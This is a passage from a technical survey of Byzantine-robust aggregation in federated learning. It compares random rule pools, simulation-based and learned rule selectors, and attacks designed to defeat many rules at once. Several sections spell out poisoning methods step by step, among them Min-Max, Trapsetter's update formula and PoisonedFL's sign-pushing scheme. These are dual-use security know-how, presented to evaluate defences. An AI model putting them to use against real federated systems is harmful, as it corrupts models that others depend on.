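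The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that every defeated rule produces the worst possible output, so a mix could survive more failures than the condition allows. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training nears its end. The true gradient shrinks, and so does the progress that any rule can make, but λ and L don't shrink because they are maxima over all the models that training might visit. The ratio therefore grows, and the share of rules that may fail drops towards zero. When honest clients hold different data, the condition must fail before the gradient reaches zero, because this heterogeneity sets a minimum error for any learning algorithm.

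The formula also shows how adding a rule can do harm. If the pool includes the plain average, a single malicious client can make that rule's output arbitrarily large. λ is then unbounded, however many sound rules the pool contains.

The draw need not be even. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, extended the condition to unequal probabilities. Let H be the most harm that the attack does through any defeated rule and P the least progress made by any undefeated one, both measured as dot products with the honest average. The undefeated rules must together have a probability greater than

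H/(H + P).

If H is three times P, that comes to three quarters, the same answer as before. This version is less pessimistic because H is the harm the attack actually does rather than a theoretical maximum. A server that has some idea which rules are sound can also satisfy the condition by drawing those rules more often.

Zhao and colleagues also bound the squared error of the mix. Each rule has a robustness coefficient κ, and its squared error under any attack is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. For the mix, they prove the same kind of bound, with κ replaced by the average of the rules' κs, weighted by the draw probabilities. That average can't be lower than the lowest κ in the pool, so by this bound the server should always use the rule with the lowest κ.

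In the damage table, the same calculation combines Krum's worst case of 8 with the median's worst case of 6 to give 6.8, but the real figure is 3.9. The figures differ because no single attack in the table produces both worst cases. All the benefit of mixing comes from the rules having different worst-case attacks, which the κ limit does not account for. The case for a random pool therefore needs evidence about which attacks defeat which rules, because the rules' individual guarantees can't support it.

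### Variety and near-copies

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind for Krum and the median. They compare two published limits on the attack scale. One is the ceiling that Fang and colleagues proved for attacks on Krum, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The other is a floor that the scale must exceed to defeat the median, which depends on how much honest updates vary. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, no single scale defeats both rules. However, both limits apply only to attackers who send a scaled and reversed average.

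The condition depends only on the ratio M/q, so only the share of rules that fail matters. If one rule in a pool of four different rules fails under some attack, M/q is 4. Adding 15 near-copies of each rule, similar enough to fail whenever the original does, gives a pool of 64 rules, of which 16 fail. M/q is still 4, so the larger pool doesn't help the server.

Adding copies of only one rule changes the ratio but doesn't help against every attack. If 14 near-copies of the median are added to a pool of one Krum and one median, a small-scale attack defeats one rule in 16, but a large-scale attack defeats the other 15. The copies only make the server draw the median more often. Adding copies can therefore serve as a crude way to set the weights. For example, an even draw from five near-copies of Krum and seven of the median selects Krum with the 5/12 probability from the damage table.

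The distinction matters for judging the 2022 experiments, where the pool of 64 rules came from four families: Krum, the coordinate-wise median, an approximate geometric median and Bulyan. Each family supplied 16 versions, and each version had its own randomly chosen norm. A norm is a way to measure the length of a vector. The p-norm is

(|x₁|ᵖ + |x₂|ᵖ + … + |x_d|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and p = 2 gives ordinary distance. The versions used values of p from 1 to 16. A larger p gives more weight to the parameters where two updates differ most.

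Against some attacks, these versions of Krum behave as different rules. For example, the malicious update that motivated Bulyan is off by 1,000 standard deviations in one of a million parameters and can get past ordinary Krum. With p = 16 and normally distributed noise, two honest updates are only about 8 standard deviations apart, while the malicious one is about 1,000 from each, so that version of Krum would easily reject it.

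The attack in the experiments instead spreads its push over all the parameters, and because the malicious clients send an average, their updates lack the noise that separates honest updates from one another. With a small ε and noisy honest updates, the malicious updates should look closer to the other updates than honest ones do under every norm, in which case all 16 versions of Krum fail together. The coordinate-wise median doesn't compare distances, so it is hard to see what a change of norm would do to it. By Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues' own argument about subsampling, a pool like this is effectively closer to four rules than to 64.

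The unusual norms also weaken the theory. For a version of Krum that uses the p-norm, the squared distance between its average output and the true gradient is at most

2σ²(1 + d^(|p − 2|/p) × (1 + 2f/(n − 2f − 2))),

where σ² bounds the variance of an honest update, taken over all its parameters together. With 12 clients, two of them malicious, the limit is about 5.3σ² for ordinary distance. For p = 16 and a million parameters it is about 590,000σ². An upper limit says little about typical behaviour, and the odd versions may work well enough in practice. But the resilience condition needs a value for β, and a limit this loose can't supply one.

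### The experiments

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues tested the full pool in 2022 with 12 clients, two of them malicious, training a small image classifier on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the main tests, every client held a random, equal share of the data. The malicious clients saw all the honest gradients and sent the reversed average, multiplied by 0.1 to defeat Krum or by 10 to defeat the median. The baseline for comparison was an ideal server that knew which clients were honest and averaged only their updates.

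On MNIST, the mix came within 2% of the ideal server's accuracy at both scales, and its accuracy fluctuated much less during training than that of Krum or the median alone. In another run at a scale of 0.2, Krum failed but the mix didn't. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues credit the mix's success to the median and geometric median versions in the pool. So far, these results follow the pattern in the damage table.

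The CIFAR-10 results fit the table less well. The scale of 0.1 corrupted Krum early in training, as intended, but the median failed at that scale too, as well as at 10. One attack therefore hurt two of the four families, and the argument for mixing depends on that not happening. However, the median's failures may owe as much to the rule as to the attack, since in the same project it sometimes failed to train even without malicious clients when the learning rate was as high as 0.1.

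A separate test gave each honest client examples of only a single digit, which makes clients' data about as different as it can get. The server averaged the updates in small random groups before applying any rule, as Karimireddy and colleagues had proposed. The mix again resisted the attack throughout training. The test covered only one dataset and one attack scale (0.1), and the result might have been quite different without the averaging step, because Krum and the median perform badly on such data even when every client is honest.

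In one variation, the attacker also randomised, switching between a scale meant for Krum and one meant for the median. This did less damage to any given rule than an attack made for that rule, because harmful pushes add up only if they continue over consecutive rounds. Drawing the rule at random exploits the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues wrote two years later that changing the rule makes an attack's effect intermittent.

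In the other variation, four of the 12 clients were malicious and the scale was 10. Bulyan was excluded from the pool because it needs at least 19 clients when four are malicious. The geometric median was vulnerable to this attack, and the scale was chosen to defeat the median. If all versions of both families failed, the attack defeated 32 of the remaining 48 rules, and M/q was 1.5. The resilience condition would then require undefeated rules to do at least twice as much good as defeated ones could do harm, which is hardly plausible. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues report that the mix still did better than the worst rule.

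This matches their general finding that, under every attack they tried, the mix beat the worst rule in the pool but lost to another rule in it. Anyone who knew which attack was coming would choose that better rule. The mix is useful when the operator doesn't know, because it gives up some accuracy against each attack to avoid the collapse that comes from picking the wrong rule.

To check that the result did not depend on any single family, the researchers removed each one in turn, leaving 48 rules. The smaller pools performed roughly as well as the full one. Dropping Bulyan raised accuracy by around 2% under both attacks, even though Bulyan differs enough from the other families to add variety. Dropping the geometric median lowered accuracy, which the researchers had expected because the attacks were designed for Krum and the median. An extra family therefore helps if it withstands the attacks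 the system faces, and otherwise weakens the pool.

Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues describe the added robustness as a free lunch, because the mix takes no longer per round than its slowest member. But it does take longer than the faster rules used alone. In their timings, aggregation took about 5.0 milliseconds per round with the mix, compared with 6.7 for Bulyan, 2.2 for Krum and 0.15 for the median. Five milliseconds is unlikely to matter when the server has to wait for its clients to compute and send their updates.

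Zhao and colleagues tested random draws on a larger scale in 2024, with 200 clients, of whom a fifth took part in each round and 2.5 to 10% were malicious. Their pool consisted of Krum (in a version that averages the ten best updates), the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. Against attacks that weren't tailored to a rule, the random draws did about as well as the fixed rules. Against tailored attacks, they emphasise the advantage of a server that hides its pool as well as its draw. An attacker who knows the pool can try each attack on all four rules beforehand and use the one that does the most damage on average.

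Even that attacker was weaker than it could have been, because it chose from a short list of attacks, each made for one of the four rules, and never searched for the update that would do the most damage to the four on average. The 2022 tests have the same gap. Their main attacks used scales known to work against Krum or the median, and even the adaptive version, which chose a new scale every round, targeted one randomly picked rule at a time. These experiments filled in the rows of the damage table for attacks that hit one rule hard. They didn't search for an attack that damages every rule, although the value of a random draw depends on that row.

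### Attacks that need only one round

These calculations all concern averages, which are a good guide only if training takes many rounds and no single round matters much. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues state this assumption. They consider settings in which gradients stay small enough that one poisoned step can't change accuracy much, and leave attacks that succeed in a single round to future work.

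Against such an attack, a random pool may be worse than one good rule. Suppose one rule in 64 has a flaw that lets an attacker ruin the model in a single step. The attacker can send the same harmful update every round until the server draws that rule. The chance of avoiding it for 100 rounds is (63/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 21%. Over the 50,000 rounds of the MNIST runs, the server draws each rule about 780 times. Every rule an operator adds to the pool therefore also has to be free of such flaws.

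MixTailor isn't meant to stop backdoors either, since its resilience condition concerns only the model's overall error.

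## The case for choosing or chaining rules by what the server observes

Instead of drawing a rule at random, the server can try several rules on the updates it receives and compare the results. In the damage table, a server that always identified the better rule would use the median against the small-scale attack and Krum against the large-scale one. The damage would be 1 unit in either case, compared with about 3.9 under the best random draw. If the server wrongly used Krum against the small-scale attack with probability e, the expected damage would be 1 + 7e, which is still lower than under the best random draw as long as e is less than 5/12.

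Choosing or chaining rules only works if the rules detect different things. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists filters that check for unusual update directions or inconsistency over time, alongside coordinate-wise and distance-based rules. Few systems use this variety. According to *Agentic Federated Learning* (2026), most robust methods still follow predefined protocols and static decision rules.

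### Simulating the attacks first

RobustTailor, the method in *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (2024), keeps the random draw but sets its probabilities by simulation. The server needs some data of its own to stand in for the honest clients' data, and a list of attacks. In outline, it plays the attacks against the rules in its pool and estimates the damage L(a, i) that attack a does to rule i. It then looks for draw probabilities p₁, …, p_M that minimise

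the largest value, over all attacks a, of p₁L(a, 1) + … + p_M L(a, M),

and uses them to draw a rule for the real updates. With the invented damage table, this gives the best mix found earlier instead of MixTailor's even draw.

The method comes with a convergence guarantee, and in the 2024 experiments it performed nearly as well as a server that knew exactly which clients were honest. It appears to weaken privacy only slightly. One version of the abstract calls this a "minor trade-off", and another says the privacy guarantees are almost the same as those of standard robust aggregation.

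If the simulation misjudges an attack's damage, the server can choose the wrong probabilities. Suppose the server's own data are much more uniform than the clients' data, so the small-scale attack seems to do 3 units of damage to Krum instead of the true 8. The server would then draw Krum with probability 5/7, and the attack would actually do 1 + 7 × 5/7 = 6 units of damage on average. That is worse than an even draw and no better than using the median every time. An attack missing from the server's list could cause a similar error.

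### Choosing by result

*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more direct method for a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of malicious clients. The server needs reference data, a small clean dataset that it holds itself. In each round, it applies every rule in its pool to the updates, which gives one candidate model per rule, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss on the reference data.

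In the earlier seven-client example, with both malicious updates at 0, Krum returned 0.2, the trimmed mean 0.67 and the median 0.8. If the honest average of 1.0 scores best on the reference data, the server keeps the median's result, the closest of the three, without having to identify the attack.

For servers without reference data, Yue and colleagues proposed a second version, which they described as a chain of filters, each applied to the output of the previous one. But in their formula, every rule receives all the original updates, and a final rule combines the rules' outputs. The final rule is normally FreqFed, which breaks each update into frequencies, as in audio or image compression, groups updates with similar low-frequency parts, and averages the largest group.

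The distinction matters because the final rule in this design combines the other rules' results and never uses a client's update directly. If the median were the final rule in the seven-client example, it would return 0.67. With two near-copies of Krum added to the pool, the results would be 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.67 and 0.8, and the final answer would drop to 0.2. Near-copies can therefore outweigh better rules. In a true chain, they would mostly be redundant, but any filter could permanently remove an honest update.

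The 2024 tests used 30 clients and 100 rounds on three tasks: recognising activities from phone sensors, classifying clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10). The clients' data differed, and the server had 100 reference examples. Yue and colleagues tried four attacks on overall accuracy and two backdoor attacks. They measured impact as the difference between test accuracy with and without the attack. Every defence had a weak point, and these are some of the clearest.

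| Defence | What it relies on | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | Distance from a running average | Failed completely on all three tasks under the sideways attack designed for it |
| FreqFed | Clusters of similar updates | The same sideways attack with 10% malicious clients; sign flipping; a reversed-average attack mixed with a backdoor |
| Divide-and-conquer | The direction along which updates vary most | Both backdoor attacks |
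| Balance | Closeness to an update computed from reference data | A backdoor attack, with an impact above 40 points at 20–50% malicious clients |

FreqFed's third failure is the most relevant to combining rules. FreqFed withstood the reversed-average attack and the backdoor separately, but its clustering step failed when half the malicious clients used one attack and half used the other. Testing one attack at a time would not have revealed this.

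Neither hybrid performed best in every comparison, but both avoided the collapses seen in the single defences. The average impact of the attacks on each hybrid stayed well below 10 points, even when 30 to 50% of clients were malicious. Both also remained robust when two groups of malicious clients used different attacks in the same round, and when the attack changed between rounds.

The results at 50% need care because the server can't tell from the updates alone which half of the clients is honest. The first version can use reference data to identify the honest half, but the second has no outside evidence. Its good average at 50% must come from features of the attacks tested, so a different attack might do much better against it.

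Yue and colleagues' comparison also helps separate the value of the pool from that of the reference data. Balance filtered updates using the same 100 examples, but the hybrid had higher overall accuracy under three of the attacks, which suggests that having several rules helped. However, on CIFAR-10, the version with reference data could do worse than the version without it under an attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones. The suggested cause is overfitting, since the server uses the same examples every round.

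Both hybrids take longer to run than a single rule. On CIFAR-10, aggregation took 1.33 seconds with reference data and 1.57 seconds without it, compared with 0.25 to 0.41 seconds for Krum, divide-and-conquer and FreqFed. The server could run the rules in parallel to save time.

### Learning which rule to use

A server can learn from experience which rule to use, instead of trying every rule in every round. SARA, an early system of this kind, treats each rule as a slot machine with an unknown payout. It mostly picks the rule with the best record but gives less-tried rules some extra credit. Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, object that a good long-run record may be a poor guide to the current round.

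Their selector therefore computes three statistics from the updates: how much their lengths vary, how well their directions agree, and how long their average is. From these it predicts each rule's reward and picks the rule with the highest

predicted reward + α × uncertainty of the prediction,

where α controls how much the selector experiments. After the round, it observes the actual reward,

change in accuracy − λ × cost of the rule,

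and updates its predictions. The server measures accuracy on a small validation set of its own. The costs are fixed at 0.1 for the plain average, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

Haque and colleagues tested the selector on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. The loud attack sends updates five times their normal length. The stealth attack gives malicious updates the same average length as honest ones, so the selector's first statistic cannot detect them. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

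| Setting | Plain average | Median | Krum | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different data, loud attack | 20.17 | 27.38 | 10.00 | 28.73 |
| Moderately different data, stealth attack | 39.43 | 33.25 | 21.41 | 38.82 |
| Similar data, loud attack | 43.29 | 44.39 | 39.97 | 44.31 |

The selector never fell more than 0.6 points below the best fixed rule, although it had no advance information about which rule that was. An operator who had committed to the median would have lost about six points in the second setting. Protection against such a poor choice is a real benefit, but there is little evidence that the selector improves on the best fixed rule, since it clearly beat every fixed rule only in the first setting, by 1.4 points.

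Haque and colleagues' interpretation of the results is also hard to accept. Krum came last in the third setting by their own final figures, yet they describe it as the best fixed rule there and credit the selector with learning to match it. In the second setting, the selector chose the unprotected plain average in 92 to 94% of rounds, yet they describe it as giving up some accuracy to protect the model's integrity. They argue that the plain average's model was compromised despite its high score, but they measured damage only by accuracy, and the stealth attack reduced the plain average's accuracy the least.

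The setting meant to control caution, λ, seems to work backwards. Haque and colleagues say that a higher λ makes the selector more cautious, but it penalises robust rules more because they have higher costs. At λ = 0.5, the median has to improve accuracy by 0.15 more than the plain average in a single round to earn the same reward (15 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1). When λ rose from 0.1 to 2, use of the plain average went from 92% to 94%.

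### Training the defence against simulated attackers

The meta-Stackelberg defence (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Stackelberg Game*) combines simulation with learning. It treats the server as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Before real training begins, the server simulates a federation, using a generative model to turn a small sample of real data into as much artificial data as it needs.

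The server then trains a defence policy, a neural network that takes in the current shared model and outputs three numbers. These set the strength of the aggregation defences and of a clean-up step applied to the model after training. The policy practises against many types of attack, including attackers that themselves learn by trial and error. The aim is a policy that adapts well. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the server looks for the θ that maximises

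the average, over attack types, of the reward earned by θ + η∇J,

where η∇J is one step of adjustment to the attack at hand, and each simulated attacker has already found its best response to the adjusted policy. During real training, the policy adjusts itself for a fixed period, 50 rounds on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10 in the experiments.

Li and colleagues proved that the training converges to an approximate solution of this game. For an error of ε, the number of iterations grows as 1/ε² and the number of samples per iteration as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 64 times as much simulated experience. The proof assumes, among other things, that a policy far from the optimum always has a steep gradient, and they acknowledge that this assumption lacks theoretical justification. They also show that the defence performs about as well against a new attack as against the attacks it practised on,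 if the new attack behaves similarly.

Their 2024 tests on CIFAR-10 used 100 clients, ten of them malicious in the attacks on overall accuracy. FLTrust is a single rule that weights each update by its similarity to an update the server computes from clean data. The learned policy here is a simpler version trained only against fixed attacks, including all those in the table. Figures are accuracy in per cent.

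| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Clipping, then median | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 70.5 |
| Reversed average | 13.7 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 68.6 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 11.2 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 51.4 | 71.1 |
| Reversed average and a backdoor | 31.0 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 51.0 | 69.5 |

The learned policy's overall accuracy was less than half a point higher than FLTrust's under each attack, so a single rule with clean data was almost as accurate as a policy that needed elaborate training. But in the mixed attack, the backdoor worked every time under FLTrust and in fewer than 1% of cases under the learned policy.

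On MNIST, the simpler policy adapted slowly to attackers that learn, and on CIFAR-10 it failed to adapt. The full version, trained against such attackers, adapted quickly. It also handled Fang and colleagues' attack, which it hadn't trained against, only slightly worse than a version that had. It protected less well when the server didn't know a backdoor's trigger, and the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training.

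### Where the reference data come from

Most of these designs need clean data at the server. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) objects that holding such data could infringe clients' privacy. Yue and colleagues suggest using public datasets or data from volunteers, such as the operator's own employees. Li and colleagues assume the server has a random sample of all the clients' data, with 100 examples for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. A sample that small may be easy to collect, but making it random is harder, because people who volunteer data may differ from those who don't.

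If the reference data are unrepresentative, the selector can choose a result that goes against the honest majority. In the seven-client example, suppose the reference data resemble those of the client at 0.2 and favour an update of 0.3. The server would then reject the median's 0.8 and choose Krum's 0.2, as the attacker wanted. A larger reference set with the same bias would still favour the wrong result, though more data can reduce random error. On Fashion-MNIST with 40% malicious clients, Yue and colleagues found that attacks generally did less harm as the reference set grew.

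A server can also try to infer what the clients' data look like. In *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the server reconstructs approximate training examples from each client's update and gives less weight to clients whose reconstructed data keep changing. The method took 7.2 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, less than Krum's 8.7 but about twice the median's 3.5. Its larger drawback is weaker privacy, because the server deliberately recovers something like the data that federated learning is meant to keep private. Li and colleagues use similar reconstructions during online adaptation and blur the results to limit the exposure.

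Some federations cannot use these designs. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that the encryption in secure aggregation complicates even simple checks on an update's length. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that in peer-to-peer federations, no single party receives all the updates that ordinary robust rules need.

### Filters that discard honest clients

Adding filters makes it harder for both malicious and honest updates to get through. If three filters each wrongly reject 20% of honest updates, independently of one another, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of honest updates pass all three. Yue and colleagues decided against keeping only the updates that every defence accepts, because the defences often disagreed and might leave nothing to average.

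*Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a rule for peer-to-peer systems that accepts an update only if it passes at least two of three filters, so an attacker can't succeed by exploiting the weakness of just one. Updates that pass all three get more weight. With the same error rates, about 90% of honest updates would pass. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of filters.

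Filtering errors do less harm if they are independent, because an honest client rejected in one round might be accepted in the next. In practice, filters are likely to keep rejecting clients with unusual data. If a hospital mainly treats a rare disease, every filter could reject its updates in every round, and the final model would learn nothing from its patients. Rance and Svoboda, in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, found that robust training methods often produce unfair models even when combined with methods meant to improve fairness.

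In Li and colleagues' experiments, clipping followed by the median gave 52.8% accuracy with no attack, 18 points less than the plain average. They had tuned the clipping to balance accuracy against protection from backdoors, so a looser setting would probably have reduced accuracy less. Despite this loss, backdoors still succeeded more than half the time against the chain.

A selector that relies on past behaviour can also keep excluding the same clients. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) studies peers that can audit only some of their neighbours in each round. It warns that always choosing the most trusted neighbours creates severe selection bias. Choosing at random avoids this bias but gives erratic results, so the paper's method combines the two.

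### Attacking the selector

An attacker can target the selector as well as the rules it chooses from. Against FedStrategist, for example, malicious clients could behave honestly whenever the server used the plain average, until that rule had a good record, and then attack. Haque and colleagues tested an attack on one of their three statistics and left attacks on several at once to future work. If the server chooses the rule with the lowest reference loss instead of drawing one at random, an attacker with similar data can run the same comparison and predict the choice.

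Yue and colleagues attacked their own hybrid with a method called Trapsetter. The attacker first trains on its own data to estimate w̃, the model that honest training would produce next. It then tests a grid of models near w̃ on held-out data, varying them along the direction of honest progress and one random direction. The least accurate model within a set distance becomes the trap, t. The malicious clients choose updates that would make a plain average equal t.

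This is the same cancellation trick that defeats the plain average, but with a nearby target. If w is the current model and the server subtracts updates from it, an honest update is roughly w − w̃. In its basic form, the malicious update simplifies to

(w − w̃) − (n/f)(t − w̃),

an honest update plus a shift. With 40% malicious clients, the shift is only 2.5 times the distance from w̃ to the trap, compared with ten times if 10% are malicious. To avoid forming an obvious cluster, each malicious client also picks its own search distance and scaling factor at random.

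With 30 to 50% malicious clients, Trapsetter's impact on the reference-data hybrid was 5 to 15 percentage points greater than that of other attacks on the activity and clothing tasks. The increase could be slightly larger for the hybrid without reference data. According to Yue and colleagues, the hybrids are good at catching unusually large updates, reversed signs and added noise. Trapsetter instead keeps its updates moderate in size and searches directly for a bad model. They suggest this makes the server switch between rules and settle on a poor solution.

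The damage could probably exceed these 5 to 15 points. Trapsetter computes its updates as if the server used a plain average, without running the hybrid's rules or its selection step. An attacker who ran them could search for updates that badly damage even the best candidate model.

Yue and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume existing defences, including their own, are secure, and that defences have to keep evolving. They still recommend hybrids. Trapsetter, which targets hybrids, is no reason to go back to a single rule, because the older reversed-average attack may do more damage to Krum or the trimmed mean than Trapsetter does.

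## The case that one attack can defeat many rules

Picking an aggregation rule at random from a pool does little to protect the server if one attack hurts every rule in the pool, and several researchers have tried to build such an attack. If they succeed, an attacker doesn't need to know which rule the server uses, and adding more rules of the same kind helps the server little.

### Hiding among the honest updates

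Most robust rules evaluate an update only by comparing it with other updates. Krum compares distances between updates, the median and the trimmed mean compare values one parameter at a time, and centred clipping measures the distance from the previous aggregate. An update that looks typical on all of these measures gets past all of these rules and can still do harm.

This is possible because models have so many parameters. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, honest values have standard deviation σ and two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart. A malicious update that sits 0.5σ below the honest mean in every parameter is only about 1,118σ from each honest update. Krum ranks it above the honest updates because it is closer to them than they are to one another. Its individual values don't stand out either, since about 31% of honest values lie farther below the mean.

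Yet the malicious update is 500σ from the honest mean, while the average of 100 honest updates typically lands only about 100σ from the true mean. Averaging mostly cancels the random differences between honest clients, but it doesn't cancel the malicious shift, because every malicious client shifts its update in the same direction.

Malicious updates are easier to hide when honest clients hold very different data. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpectralKrum* that ordinary variation in each parameter in this setting comes close to the level at which a rule would filter it. Honest updates may also split into several groups, and Krum can then select a malicious update that lies between them as if it were the consensus. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with highly skewed data, Krum averaged 26 to 28% accuracy across attacks, worse than the coordinate-wise median.

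Their own defence adds a second kind of check to Krum. The server finds the main directions in which the model has moved in past rounds, runs Krum on the part of each update that lies along those directions, and discards updates with an unusually large remainder. This did about as well as other defences, or better, against reversed updates and some attacks designed to imitate the past directions. But it had no consistent advantage over simpler rules when malicious updates stayed within the normal variation among honest updates. Such updates look normal under both checks, even though the checks are quite different.

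### Building an attack without the rule

The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) follows this logic directly. For each parameter, every malicious client sends

honest mean − z × honest standard deviation.

As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker assumes that honest values follow a normal curve and chooses the largest z for which

Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋) / (n − f),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The aim is for the malicious clients and the honest clients beyond them to form a majority, so that the median lands on the malicious value. With 1,000 honest clients and 250 malicious ones, a majority is 626, so the attacker needs 376 honest values farther out than its own. That gives a z of about 0.32.

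In Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks from 2021, the attacker instead pushes the malicious update as far as a distance limit allows, and that limit does not depend on the server's rule. The malicious clients send the average of the honest updates plus γ times a fixed harmful direction, the same form that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used for their tailored attacks. In Min-Max, the attacker raises γ until the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update equals the greatest distance between two honest updates. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to the honest updates, which may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest update.

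In the earlier example, five honest clients sent 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9. The greatest distance between any two of these values is 1.7, so under Min-Max the two malicious clients can send values as low as 0.2. Under Min-Sum they can send 0.1, where the sum of squared distances to the honest values is 5.55, the same as for the honest client at 1.9. With either attack, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median each return the same value as under the best attack tailored to that rule.

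The attacks can be compared in the larger example of 1,000 honest and 250 malicious clients used earlier, assuming honest training would raise every parameter by 0.15σ. If honest updates vary independently and equally in all parameters, Min-Max allows a shift of about one standard deviation, and Min-Sum allows almost exactly the same shift. The table gives the average output per parameter, in units of σ, when the trimmed mean drops 250 values from each end.

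| Attack | Malicious value | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Min-Max | −0.85 | −0.85 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Under Min-Max, all three rules move the model backwards. Choosing one of them at random each round would therefore also move it backwards every time, so the resilience condition for a random pool fails regardless of its other quantities. The cautious attack moves the model backwards only under Krum and the median, but it slows progress under the trimmed mean to less than a third of normal.

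Inner product manipulation, from 2020, exploits a different weakness. Many guarantees limit how far a rule's output can be from the true gradient but don't require the two to point the same way. If the gradient is 1 unit long and the guarantee allows an error of 2, the rule may return the exact reverse of the gradient without breaking its guarantee. The malicious clients send the reversed average, scaled by ε. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues used this attack against their random pool, and they also base their reply to this section's argument on it, because different scales suit different rules.

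### How the damage compares with tailored attacks

Real updates are less tidy than those in the example, and the measured damage is smaller. The 2024 experiments in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* allow a fairly direct comparison. They used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked a tenth of all clients in each round. All the attackers in the table saw every honest update, and the tailored ones also knew the aggregation rule. The table gives error rates in per cent, and its tailored column shows the worse result of the 2019 and 2021 attacks.

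| Data and rule | No attack | Tailored | Min-Max | Min-Sum | *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 34.8 | 45.0 | 44.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 34.5 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 46.0 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 34.7 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Shopping records, MultiKrum | 11.1 | 17.0 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Shopping records, median | 16.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 16.1 |
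| Shopping records, trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 8.8 |

On the photographs, knowing the rule gave the attacker almost no advantage. Min-Max did about as much harm as the tailored attacks under MultiKrum and slightly more under the median. On the shopping records, the tailored attack raised the trimmed mean's error by 62 points, compared with 12 for Min-Max. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* had almost no effect in any of these cases. The advantage of tailoring therefore varies a lot between tasks, so neither side of the dispute can rely on one dataset.

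Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025 and averaged each attack's effect over all the defences in their benchmark. The next table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent when clients send a gradient after every training step. The 2019 tailored attack is the version made for Krum, used against every defence.

| Attack | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, differing data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, differing data |
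|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
| Inner product manipulation | 67.3 | 42.1 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| 2019 attack tailored to Krum | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |

On the digit task, the harm these attacks did depended on how much honest clients' updates varied. Min-Max reduced average accuracy to 87.2% when clients held similar data and to 27.6% when they didn't. In the second case, it also did more harm than the attack designed for Krum. On CIFAR-10 with differing data, the Krum attack did the most harm of all, even though most of the rules it faced were not Krum. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of *A Little Is Enough* on CIFAR-10 to its formula, which sets z too low for that task, so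 an attacker would have to tune it by hand.

An attack may look strong on these averages because it ruined a few weak defences, without harming the strong ones. Random noise was the most harmful attack in two of the four columns, although Krum and the median usually cope well with it. The benchmark includes defences that noise defeats easily, and they pull the average down.

### Attacks that need neither the rule nor the honest updates

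The attacks described so far need at least an estimate of the honest mean and spread. PoisonedFL, proposed in the 2024 paper, needs only the shared model, which the server already sends to every participating client.

Before training begins, the attacker picks a random direction, +1 or −1, for each parameter, and all its clients push that way in every round. Moving a model far enough in a random direction ruins it, so the direction doesn't have to oppose honest training. But the pushes must add up across rounds. In a test on MNIST with the trimmed mean, the updates in Fang and colleagues' attack changed sign in only about 10% of parameters from one round to the next for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. Later the share rose above 40%, the pushes cancelled, and the model recovered.

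The sizes of the pushes also have to look plausible. The attacker roughly estimates the honest clients' contribution by taking the latest change in the shared model and subtracting its own previous update, rescaled to the same length. It copies the relative sizes of the entries in this estimate, then sets the length of its update to c times the length of the latest change, starting with c = 8.

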